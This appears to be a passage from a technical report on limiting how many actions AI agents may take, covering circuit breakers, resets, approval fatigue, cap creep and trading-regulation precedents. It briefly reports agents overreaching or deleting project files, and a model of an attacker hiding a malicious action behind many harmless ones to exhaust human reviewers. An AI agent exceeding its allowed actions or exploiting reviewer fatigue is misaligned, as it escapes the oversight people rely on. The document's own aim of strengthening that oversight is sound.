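The last stage is to enforce the cap for a few agents whose mistakes are easy to undo. This is the first time the cap halts real work, so it shows how long people take to respond, whether they can tell a false trip from a runaway agent, and whether the job resumes properly.

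If three agents each have six false trips a year, they will average only 1.5 a month between them, with a 22% chance of none in a given month. The company may need to cause a false trip by lowering one agent's cap for an hour while the people responsible are at work. A trial with three agents also won't show what happens when thirty agents reach a shared limit together. Some of these tests will be worth repeating after the model or workload changes.

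### Cloudflare's limit of 200

A limit far above normal use can still cause serious trouble if nobody has planned what happens when something reaches it. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had what its chief executive called its worst outage since 2019. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains it in detail. The outage did not involve an AI agent.

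Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring software reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to judge requests. It accepted at most 200 features, a limit meant to control how much memory it set aside. Cloudflare was using about 60, so the limit was more than three times normal use.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query then began returning duplicate rows, and the new feature file had more than 200 entries. (Prince also says that the file doubled in size. That would give only about 120 features, and he doesn't explain the difference.)

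The program had no way to handle a file over the limit, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Prince gives the start as 11:20 in his text and 11:28 in his timeline. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal at 17:06.

Continuing with a made-up value also did damage. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so those who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

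A higher limit might have avoided this outage, but it wouldn't have fixed how the program handled oversized files. The program could have rejected the new file and kept using the old one. Cloudflare has since adopted that approach, and it now releases such changes gradually, with automatic checks, rather than to the whole network at once.

The cause was also hard to find. The system produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team first suspected an attack and wasn't confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. When an agent trips its cap, the alert should name the cap, the count and the job, so that nobody has to search for the cause.

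### Warn, throttle, queue, ask or halt

A company can respond to a reached limit in five main ways:

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Early signs of trouble that the agent or a person can still correct | The agent carries on, or nobody reads the warning |
| Throttle | Good work that can finish late | A runaway continues at the refill rate |
| Queue | Actions that will still be right hours later | Faulty actions run after the fault has ended |
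| Ask a person | Large, plausible jobs in working hours | The work waits all night for an answer |
| Halt | Actions whose harm is lasting or keeps growing | A job stops halfway |

In *Agent Circuit Breakers*, Pan recommends warning the agent before stopping it. If the agent has made the same call five times with the same result, the software tells it to try something else or report failure. If the agent continues, the software stops it. Pan says this greatly reduces false trips but gives no measurements. Warning first does little harm when the repeated call is a search, but it is too risky when each repeat sends a payment.

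AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends a throttle that gradually slows an agent as it nears its daily budget, and separate limits that halt a session if it has run too many steps or cost too much. The aim is to slow normal high traffic and stop faulty sessions. AWS also recommends that software outside the agent's own control loop check the limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day before a call.

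That is a sensible division, but the limiter needs a way to distinguish the two cases. The month-end job and the slow runaway both make 900 updates an hour, and AWS's advice doesn't cover how to tell them apart.

A throttle can also delay the halt for hours. Suppose design C slows the agent to 300 updates an hour when 100 permits are left. Permits then return as fast as the agent uses them, so the bucket never empties. A runaway could continue for about six hours before it reached the daily cap of 2,000. The throttle therefore needs its own time limit. If the agent is still at the reduced rate after 30 minutes, the software should halt it and call someone. A runaway would make 150 more wrong updates in that half hour, at a cost of $750.

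Queues have a similar problem if the agent can submit work without waiting for each result. In an hour, the fast runaway would submit 4,800 updates to design C, which would carry out 500 and queue the other 4,300. Even if someone then stopped the agent, the queue would keep making wrong updates for another five hours, until it reached the daily cap, so whoever halts an agent must also be able to freeze its queue.

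Asking a person works best if the agent pauses while it waits. Pan suggests freezing the agent's state and passing the partial work to a reviewer, so that a false trip doesn't destroy that work. The request needs a deadline, and the agent should halt if no one has answered by then.

A reasonable plan for the customer-records agent is to alert the person on duty when 100 permits remain, and to pause the agent and ask when the bucket is empty. The agent should halt at once if it exceeds its separate limit for customer emails.

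### Stopping between batches

The main objection to a halt is that it can leave a job half done. The harm depends on where the job stops. A safe stopping point is one where everything done so far is complete and consistent, and someone can resume the job without repeating any of it.

The billing job can have many such points if it works in batches of 50 customers. The database applies all the changes in a batch or none of them, and a log records each finished batch. The limiter reserves 50 permits before each batch. If there aren't enough, the agent stops without starting the batch.

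Reserving permits this way keeps the agent within its cap. If it could instead finish the current batch after the bucket was empty, it could make up to 49 extra updates. Batches must be much smaller than the bucket, though. With 200 permits, a batch of 250 could never start.

Migrating a database to a new format needs more preparation. If the agent converts records in place and stops halfway, neither the old program nor the new one can read all of them. It is safer to copy the records into a new table and switch programs over only when the copy is complete. A halt then leaves the old table in use and only delays the migration.

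Some jobs have steps that can't be grouped into one database transaction, such as reserving stock, charging a card and booking a courier. The saga pattern, an old method that *Token Budgets* adapts for agents' spending, gives each step an action that reverses it. If the agent halts after charging the card, the software can refund the charge and release the stock. An email can't be reversed, so it should be sent after every step that might fail.

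Even with safe stopping points, the company needs a way to stop the agent immediately in an emergency. If an agent is deleting accounts, it is better to stop it partway through a batch than to let it finish.

### Resetting the agent

Circuit breakers for web services usually reset themselves. Microsoft suggests starting with a five-second break. LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests to AI models, describes a breaker that waits 60 seconds after its data store fails, then sends one test request and resumes normal traffic if it succeeds.

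Short breaks suit a service that is briefly overloaded and recovers by itself, but waiting won't usually fix a runaway agent. If design C reset itself with a full bucket after five seconds, the fast runaway would still make about 4,650 updates an hour, compared with 4,800 without a cap, until it reached the daily limit. A test request doesn't help much either, because a wrong update can succeed as well as a right one.

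For an agent that changes records, a person should make the reset and follow a few rules:

1. Find out which job tripped the cap, and look at a sample of its latest actions.
2. Check whether those actions moved the job forward.
3. Delete or approve anything still waiting in the queue.
4. Restart with a small number of permits, perhaps 20, and check the results before restoring the rest.

A full bucket at step 4 would let an unrepaired fault make at least 200 more wrong updates. If the trip was a false alarm, the person can give the job enough permits to finish, with any left over expiring when the job ends. Without them, the job may trip the cap again within minutes.

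Work that piled up during the halt can overload systems after the restart. When Cloudflare restored its feature file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed its customer dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30, according to Prince. If the company halts several agents at once, it should restart them a few at a time.

### If the limiter itself fails

The limiter is also software, so it can crash or lose its counts. When it does, the agents can either carry on without a cap (failing open) or stop until the limiter works again (failing closed).

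Companies that serve web traffic often choose to fail open. Uber does so to avoid causing its own outages. LaunchDarkly lets all traffic through when it can't read its counters and describes this as failing "dangerously".

Google had the opposite problem on 12 June 2025. According to its report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and repeatedly crashed the program that checks quotas. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so the gradual release never tested it. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's promise that the program will fail open in future.

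These limiters mainly protect services from too much traffic, and refusing every request would itself be an outage. An action cap protects against wrong actions, so failing open may not suit it. But failing open can be cheap if the failure is short. With the earlier figures of two runaways a year, $5 per wrong update and $400 per halt, the expected damage from one hour without a cap is less than $2. It takes about 16 hours to reach $400, the cost of one halt.

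That estimate assumes the limiter and the agent fail independently. They may not, because a runaway agent could overload the database that stores the counts. Failing open is also dangerous if nobody notices, because the agent seems to work normally and the company could go for months without a cap.

There are options between the two. Cloudflare now uses the last good settings first, and chooses between open and closed case by case only if it has none. LiteLLM falls back to a second database for its rate limits. The customer-records agent could have a small local counter, kept outside the agent, that allows another 200 updates while the main limiter is down and then stops the agent between batches. Emails and payments should stop immediately. An alert should go out as soon as the main limiter stops responding. The company can test all of this by switching the limiter off during the simulated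 runaway.

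## How routine approvals raise a cap until it no longer protects

When legitimate work trips a cap, the person who resets the agent can give it just enough permits to finish the job. Raising the cap permanently is often easier, because the same job then won't trip it next month. If a company does this repeatedly, the cap can end up too high to stop anything, even though nobody decided to remove it.

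Routine approvals can weaken a cap in three ways, which often work together. People who see many similar requests stop reading them closely. Each increase becomes the starting point for the next. And the company calculates its next cap from a log that includes the bursts people approved.

### Raising the cap by a quarter each month

Suppose the customer-records agent starts with design C's ordinary bucket, which holds 200 permits and refills at 300 an hour. Every month somebody asks for a 25% higher refill rate because a job has tripped the cap, and the approver agrees. None of the increases has an end date. After n approvals, the refill rate is

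r = 300 × 1.25^n

After twelve approvals, the cap is about 4,366 actions an hour. The thirteenth raises it to about 5,457, above the fast runaway's rate of 4,800, so the cap no longer stops even that runaway.

The cap stops protecting against the slow runaway much earlier, at the fifth approval. The table uses the same assumptions as before: one slow and one fast runaway a year, a cost of $5 per wrong update, and 12 hours before a person notices a runaway that never trips the cap.

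| Approval | Refill rate (r) | Slow runaway trips after | Fast runaway trips after | Damage this approval adds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 updates | 213 updates | |
| 1st | 375 | 343 | 217 | about $230 |
| 2nd | 469 | 417 | 222 | about $400 |
| 3rd | 586 | 573 | 228 | about $810 |
| 4th | 732 | 1,074 | 236 | about $2,550 |
| 5th | 916 | never | 247 | about $48,700 |
| 12th | 4,366 | never | 2,210 | about $7,400 |
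| 13th | 5,457 | never | never | about $277,000 |

If a false trip costs $400, each of the first two increases roughly pays for itself if it prevents one false trip a year. The fifth would have to prevent about 120 a year to break even. But all five requests look the same to an approver who compares the new cap only with last month's, because each is for a 25% increase.

Testing the cap with a fast runaway wouldn't reveal the problem either. After five approvals, the runaway makes only 34 more wrong updates before it trips the cap than it did at the start, and those extra updates take about 25 seconds.

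The table leaves out the daily cap of 2,000 updates. If that cap were still in place, the fifth approval would add only about $4,700 a year. But large jobs can trip a daily cap too, and then somebody is likely to ask for a higher one.

Compounding matters most for the fast runaway. If each approval added a fixed 75 permits an hour, a quarter of the original rate, the cap would stop catching the fast runaway after 60 approvals instead of the 13 it takes with compounding, and the slow one after eight instead of five. The slow runaway is only three times as fast as the original refill rate, so a handful of increases of almost any kind will raise the refill rate to match it.

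Increases like these can be reasonable if the work grows just as fast. Headroom, the cap divided by the number of updates in a busy normal hour, starts at 300/220, or about 1.4. If the number of updates in a busy hour also grew by 25% a month, it would reach about 3,200 after a year and headroom would still be 1.4. If the work stayed the same, headroom would rise to almost 20 over that year.

### Exceptions that outlast their purpose

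A single exception that nobody ends can also remove a safeguard entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Many coding tools make it easy to turn one approval into a permanent one. By default, Claude Code asked users before running a command, but they could write an "allow-rule" that allowed all later commands of a certain type. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows the agent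 to do almost anything.

A rule about which commands an agent may run stays in the settings until somebody removes it, so the share of users with such a rule can keep rising even if people write new ones no faster than before. This resembles a cap that people raise but rarely lower, except that the rules don't limit how many commands the agent runs.

### When approved bursts become the baseline

A cap can also rise without anyone asking if the company recalculates it from recent activity. Suppose the customer-records agent needs to repair a large batch of records, and somebody approves 600 updates an hour for eight hours. The repair, like an eight-hour runaway, lasts long enough to raise the 99th percentile of a 30-day history, here from 220 to 600 updates an hour. If the company keeps the same ratio of refill rate to 99th percentile, 300/220, the new refill rate is about 818 updates an hour.

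The next large job can then run at 818 an hour without approval. If it runs at that rate for eight hours, the next recalculation raises the cap to about 1,116, which is too high to stop the slow runaway. Each month in which the agent spends eight hours at its limit raises the cap by another 36%.

An analyst who finds a runaway in the log can remove those hours, but approved bursts are harder to exclude because they were legitimate work. To exclude one, the analyst needs to know it was a one-off, which an ordinary activity log doesn't record.

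Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let the Agent Do It?* that when a tool learns from a user's past decisions, repeated approval doesn't show that the user wants it to give the same answer in future, because they may have kept clicking "allow" when tired or in a hurry. Similarly, an approved burst shows only that somebody let it through that day.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people must keep clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, which gives the most direct evidence, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. An earlier Anthropic figure, which Salerno and colleagues quote, was 93%.

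A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. That suggests they read some requests, but plans may need correcting more often than single commands do.

Anthropic therefore also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

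The decline fits approval fatigue, but it may have other causes. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, testers who click quickly may have been more common among those who had already seen 50 requests. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users.

Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That gives it a reason to make manual approval look bad, but 13.6% is so low that a fairer test would probably still show manual approval performing poorly.

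*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a slower shift in real work, where people reviewed code changes written by agents. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience with such changes. Approval rose with experience for 65% of the 343 reviewers analyzed individually, while the calendar date made little difference. The agents' changes didn't get smaller over time, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

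These checks make it less likely that the rise came from better models or from reviewers becoming more lenient about everything. They don't rule out that reviewers learned to give agents more suitable tasks, because changes of the same size can differ in how difficult they are or how well they are written.

Some bad approvals have little to do with fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day in which an agent took only 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The table shows how often participants approved these actions when prompted.

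| How participants supervised the agent | Overreaching requests they approved |
|---|---|
| Approved actions one at a time | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Relied on an automated reviewer, which sometimes asked them | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Wrote four rules first, then answered the requests those rules sent to them | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Participants' own rules determined which requests they saw, so the last figure doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. But eighteen actions are too few to cause the fatigue that builds up over hundreds of requests, and even the most cautious group approved two in five, so many participants probably didn't recognise the overreach or didn't mind it.

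### What practitioners report

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring".

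But nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain more access. These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may not notice when their attention slips, so the researchers suspect that the 33.6% figure is too low.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub issue trackers. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described ways to attack the agents or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

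Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports. In 31, a person had to approve a command without being able to tell what it would do. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168. A report could have more than one cause.

We can't tell from these reports whether automatic approval makes damage more likely. Eighty of the 290 reports, about 28%, involved automatic approval, but according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. If those sessions were no more dangerous than others, they would still account for about a quarter of the reports. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 products and the two sources define automatic approval differently.

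### A model in which more review lets more danger through

If people tire, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Software gives each action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions through and sends the others to a person, which Turan calls escalation. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

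reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests the person has reviewed so far, and C is the number they can review before they tire. If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The share they catch then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

Danger can therefore get through in two ways. If the software sends few actions to the person, it lets some dangerous ones through itself. If it sends many, the person becomes tired and approves them. The total is lowest somewhere in between:

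| Requests before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The result depends on that assumption, as Turan acknowledges, because escalating everything would always be safest if the reviewer never tired. Turan alone also decided which of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, and many of them were deliberately hard to judge.

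The reviewer in Turan's model starts out perfect, and their catch rate never falls below 20%. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which is worse than the model's reviewer at their most tired. The table therefore doesn't justify aiming to escalate 64% or 72% of a company's agents' actions. It is still a useful warning that adding approvals can backfire if they compete for one person's attention.

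Turan also modelled an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to a person with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent only 26%, the attack didn't begin to succeed until after about 100 harmless actions. A tight cap could overload the person reviewing cap requests in the same way without an attacker, because legitimate work would keep hitting the cap and producing routine requests.

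### Trust and active monitoring

People may also approve requests often because they have good reason to trust the agent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

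Anthropic thinks experienced users no longer approve each step, but let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. Anthropic also found that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that they had good reason to intervene less.

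The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of close attention than it appears, because some of it may be the same objections made in a different way. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but someone who has turned requests off has to interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers the same study under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

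People also interrupt for many reasons. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is closer to what a cap is meant to catch.

The comparison between new and experienced users also has a selection problem. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code's default setting also required manual approval, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they wanted.

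In February, Anthropic presented automatic approval as compatible with active supervision, but in August it suggested that many users approve requests by reflex. Both could be true, since people may ignore routine requests but still watch the overall result. Salerno and colleagues also found that supervision varies, with 40.2% of those surveyed saying they let agents run with little active monitoring.

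A developer who sees Claude Code repeating itself can stop it within a minute, but the customer-records agent also works at night and at weekends. Even if its users monitor it well during the day, that isn't a good reason to raise a cap that also has to work while they are asleep.

### From permission requests to cap increases

These studies all concern permission for single actions or the review of single code changes. None tracked requests to raise a cap or quota over time, so the monthly increases of 25% are a worked example, and the evidence doesn't show how common such a pattern is.

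Approvers may read requests for a higher cap more carefully than ordinary permission requests. These requests are less frequent, usually come with a reason, and may go to somebody who isn't waiting for the job to finish. In those ways they are more like plans, which Claude Code users reject 39% of the time, than commands, which users reject 3% of the time.

A risky cap increase is harder to recognise than a dangerous command. Anyone who understands a command that deletes a database will find it alarming, but a request to raise a cap from 732 to 916 updates an hour doesn't look alarming unless the approver knows that a runaway agent might make 900. Seeing a proposed cap could also make the approver more likely to accept it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before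 forming their own.

They also argue that people who oversee automated work gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need to oversee it. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation and doesn't test this for caps, but the concern is plausible for the customer-records agent. Somebody who used to run the month-end billing could tell whether 2,700 updates was normal, but after a few years in which only the agent has done that job, perhaps nobody in the department can.

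Approvers also get misleading feedback. When they refuse an increase, the job stays unfinished and a colleague complains right away. Approving one usually does no visible harm until there is a runaway. If slow runaways happen at random, once a year on average, there is a 66% chance that the approver sees none in the first five months, by which time the cap would no longer protect against them.

How much fatigue matters depends on the number of requests. Suppose one person handles the trips for thirty agents like this one. With each agent's cap at the 99th percentile, there would be about 64 false trips per agent each year, or 37 a week in total. Someone handling that many could easily start approving increases without reading the details. Design C would produce only three or four a week, leaving time to read each one properly. But increases compound even when the approver reads every request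 carefully, and five increases to one agent's refill rate would still let the slow runaway through.

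## Granting increases and reviewing the cap

In the example of monthly 25% increases, the fifth approval added far more risk than the first four but looked just like them. A request for an increase should therefore state how much more damage the agent could do under the higher cap if it failed. The company also has to review the cap when nobody has requested a change, because an increase can stay in force long after people have forgotten the reason for it.

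### What a request should contain

A complete request has six parts:

1. The job that needs the increase, and why it can't run more slowly under the present cap.
2. The number of actions the job will take, its highest hourly rate and the time it will end.
3. A replay of an earlier run or a trial through the limiter, to find the smallest increase that lets the job finish.
4. The extra damage a runaway could do under the new cap, in actions and in money.
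5. The name of an approver who doesn't gain from the job.
6. An end time, at which software restores the old cap without anyone having to remember.

Software can use the earlier formula, v × b / (v − r), to calculate the fourth item for each runaway speed the company worries about. If people have to calculate it by hand, many requests will probably arrive without it.

A good approver for the customer-records agent is the person who looks after the customer database, since they would have to repair any damage. If each request takes an hour of staff time at $80, six requests a year cost $480.

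### A good request: repairing 3,600 addresses

Suppose a faulty import has put the wrong postcode on 3,600 customer records, and letters go out to those customers tomorrow morning. The head of customer service asks for a temporary increase in the agent's cap so that it can correct the records this afternoon.

A trial on 200 copied records took 204 updates because four needed a second attempt. The full job should take about 3,670 updates, so the request is for 3,700. At 900 updates an hour, the job will run from one o'clock until shortly after five, and the allowance ends at six. If the trial's timestamps are extended to the full length of the job and run through the limiter, the ordinary bucket trips after 300 updates.

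The repair can't wait, but it would take three and a half days under the daily cap of 2,000 updates, because the agent's usual work takes up 960 of them and leaves about 1,040.

The safest way to grant the request is to give the job its own allowance of 3,700 updates, which never refills, and leave the agent's ordinary bucket and daily cap unchanged. If every update in the job went wrong, the damage would be $18,500. The approver can reduce that by releasing 400 updates first and checking a random sample of 50 changed records before releasing the rest. The sample has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong update if 5% of the updates are wrong, but only about a 40% chance if 1% are.

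### A bad request: 1,000 an hour from now on

Suppose a sales manager writes that the agent has hit its cap twice since spring and asks for a refill rate of 1,000 an hour "so this stops happening". The manager gives no volume or end time and plans to approve the request personally.

With a refill rate of 1,000, the slow runaway never empties the bucket. If nobody notices it for 12 hours, it makes 10,800 wrong updates instead of 300. The fast runaway makes about 253 instead of 213. With one runaway of each kind a year, the increase adds about $52,700 to the expected yearly damage and saves at most $2,400, the cost of design C's six false trips. If the daily cap of 2,000 stays in place, the extra damage falls to about $8,700, which is still more than three times the maximum saving.

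The approver should refuse the increase but look into the complaint. The log shows that both trips came from a quarterly price job, which makes 450 updates in half an hour. The refill covers 150 of them, so the job needs a bucket of 300 permits instead of 200. A scheduled allowance for that half hour, four times a year, solves the manager's problem and barely affects what a runaway agent can do.

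### Temporary and permanent increases

The address repair shouldn't affect the baseline. The limiter can mark each of the repair's updates with the approval number, so whoever next calculates the agent's normal use can leave them out. If the same kind of job needs a third or fourth exception, it has become part of the normal work and should have a scheduled allowance.

A permanent increase needs evidence that ordinary work has grown. Suppose the company gains customers and the 99th-percentile hour, excluding approved bursts and malfunctions, rises from 220 updates to 280 and stays there for three months. Keeping the same ratio of refill rate to busy-hour use gives a new rate of about 382. The two runaways together would then make about 51 more wrong updates a year, costing roughly $260. That is reasonable if the old cap would have caused even one extra false trip.

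Permanent increases are best left to a scheduled review. A person whose agent has just hit its cap wants it running again within the hour, and a temporary increase is enough for that. The reviewer should also see the cap from a year ago, so that they notice if small increases have added up.

### The law on automated orders

Investment firms have dealt with similar problems for years, because faulty trading software can send thousands of orders before anyone reacts. Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires these firms to cap the number of messages they send to a market and to count each order against their limits immediately.

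Firms must also count how many times a trading strategy repeats. After a number of repeats the firm sets in advance, the system must shut down until a designated staff member turns it back on. The regulation calls this control a "throttle", but it works like a trip.

A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. These conditions are good support for tying each increase to one job, ending it automatically and involving someone outside the team that wants it. The article doesn't require a replay or an estimate of the extra damage, and it doesn't explicitly bar the designated person from benefiting from the trade.

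Exchanges have similar duties. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member sends per second. According to *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, they also need a procedure for authorising orders above their size limits when a member asks. This permission covers a specific order or set of orders, and is temporary in the text that Better Regulation publishes.

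These rules leave firms and exchanges to choose the numbers. Regulators' cases against three banks show more about how limits fail in practice.

### Goldman Sachs: circuit breakers lifted by hand

On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned orders that should have stayed inside the firm into live ones, all priced at $1. The firm sent about 16,000 of these orders to options exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015), the US markets regulator. Goldman had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing messages above a certain rate, but an employee lifted several of them.

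Staff did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the SEC's order on the law blog SEC Actions. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. The SEC found that Goldman hadn't properly circulated its policy on the breakers and that the staff responsible for them didn't fully understand it. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

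Of the three cases, this is the closest to an action cap, because the limit was on the rate of messages and a person removed it during a real fault. The case supports naming the approver in advance and requiring their explicit agreement, since here a lack of objection was treated as permission. It also supports finding the cause of a trip before resetting anything. The breakers weren't the only problem, since the SEC says that tighter price checks would have intercepted thousands of the orders.

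Naming an approver in a policy document may not prevent unapproved changes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) sets out the UK bank supervisor's case against Citigroup's London trading firm. It describes traders who changed a limit on the value of their own price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, which they could do by typing in a new number. Each change needed a committee's approval, but the traders didn't know that and never asked for it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so the total isn't evidence that the limit rose steadily. For an action cap, the limiter should reject any change that has no recorded approval from someone other than the person making it.

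### Merrill Lynch: limits too high to stop anything

Merrill Lynch limited the size of its orders, but the limits were too high to be useful. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) cites a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. One permitted order could equal about 63 days of normal trading. The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and the firm paid $12.5 million, also without admitting or denying the findings.

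A mistaken order for 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys drove the share price down by more than 99% in under two seconds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. Merrill Lynch's limits mostly ranged from 5 million to 25 million shares per order, far above the size of this order.

Senior managers of the business units chose many of these thresholds, which is a reason to have someone else approve them. Merrill periodically reviewed its controls and concluded that they worked as expected, but it never considered in those reviews whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. People reviewing an action cap can make the same mistake if they confirm only that the limiter is running.

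After the SEC's investigation began, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. The SEC doesn't report how many legitimate orders the new limits blocked, so the case is good evidence that the old limits were too high, but not that 50,000 was right. The old limits also seem to have been set too high from the start rather than loosened gradually.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and an increase that nobody ended

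On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million as the number of units, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the firm's controls stopped most of it, but $1.4 billion of shares were still sold. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two UK regulators imposed penalties of about £61.6 million, based on figures in the FCA (2024) announcement.

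The trader saw a single pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override. The rest were soft, and one click dismissed them all. The warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because market data was missing. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained traders to click through warnings.

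This is an argument for keeping the cap request form short, with the extra damage an increase would allow at the top, and for holding back any request where the software can't calculate that damage. But a clear figure isn't always enough. The trader clicked "OK" on the next pop-up even though it showed a total of about $196 billion.

Hard blocks worked better, stopping $248 billion of the orders before that second pop-up. Citigroup's New York desk also had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. London had no such limit, and the FCA said one would have prevented the incident. An action cap can have a similar ceiling that ordinary approvals can't exceed. If raising the customer-records agent's refill rate above 600 required a full review, the slow runaway would always trip the 200-permit bucket after at most 600 updates.

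Another of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, the desk that handled electronic orders raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident, more than two years later. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders, although the FCA doesn't say how many. Citigroup restored the old threshold four days after the incident.

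This is the best of the precedents for ending increases automatically, because the increase had a sensible reason that later stopped applying. An end date in April 2020 might have been too early, while markets were still volatile, so the desk would have needed a way to renew the increase for another month by giving a reason. Software should also carry out the change. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes another limit change at Citigroup that had not taken effect six months after the request.

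### How agents differ from trading systems

Exchanges can sometimes undo trading mistakes. Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million in 2013 but lost about $38 million, because exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. A company can't take back an email that a customer has read, so it needs to be stricter than a trading firm about raising the cap on irreversible actions like this.

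Outsiders also watch markets closely. The exchange noticed when Citigroup's software started sending duplicate orders in May 2021. If the customer-records agent makes mistakes at night, the first outsiders to notice may be customers who get the wrong bill.

Orders are also easier to compare than agents' actions because each order has a price and a quantity. A firm can therefore limit the money at stake directly, while a company running agents has to estimate what each tool call could cost.

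Agents are easier to control than trading systems in one way, because most office jobs can wait an hour for an approver to read the request properly, while a blocked trading order may lose its value within seconds.

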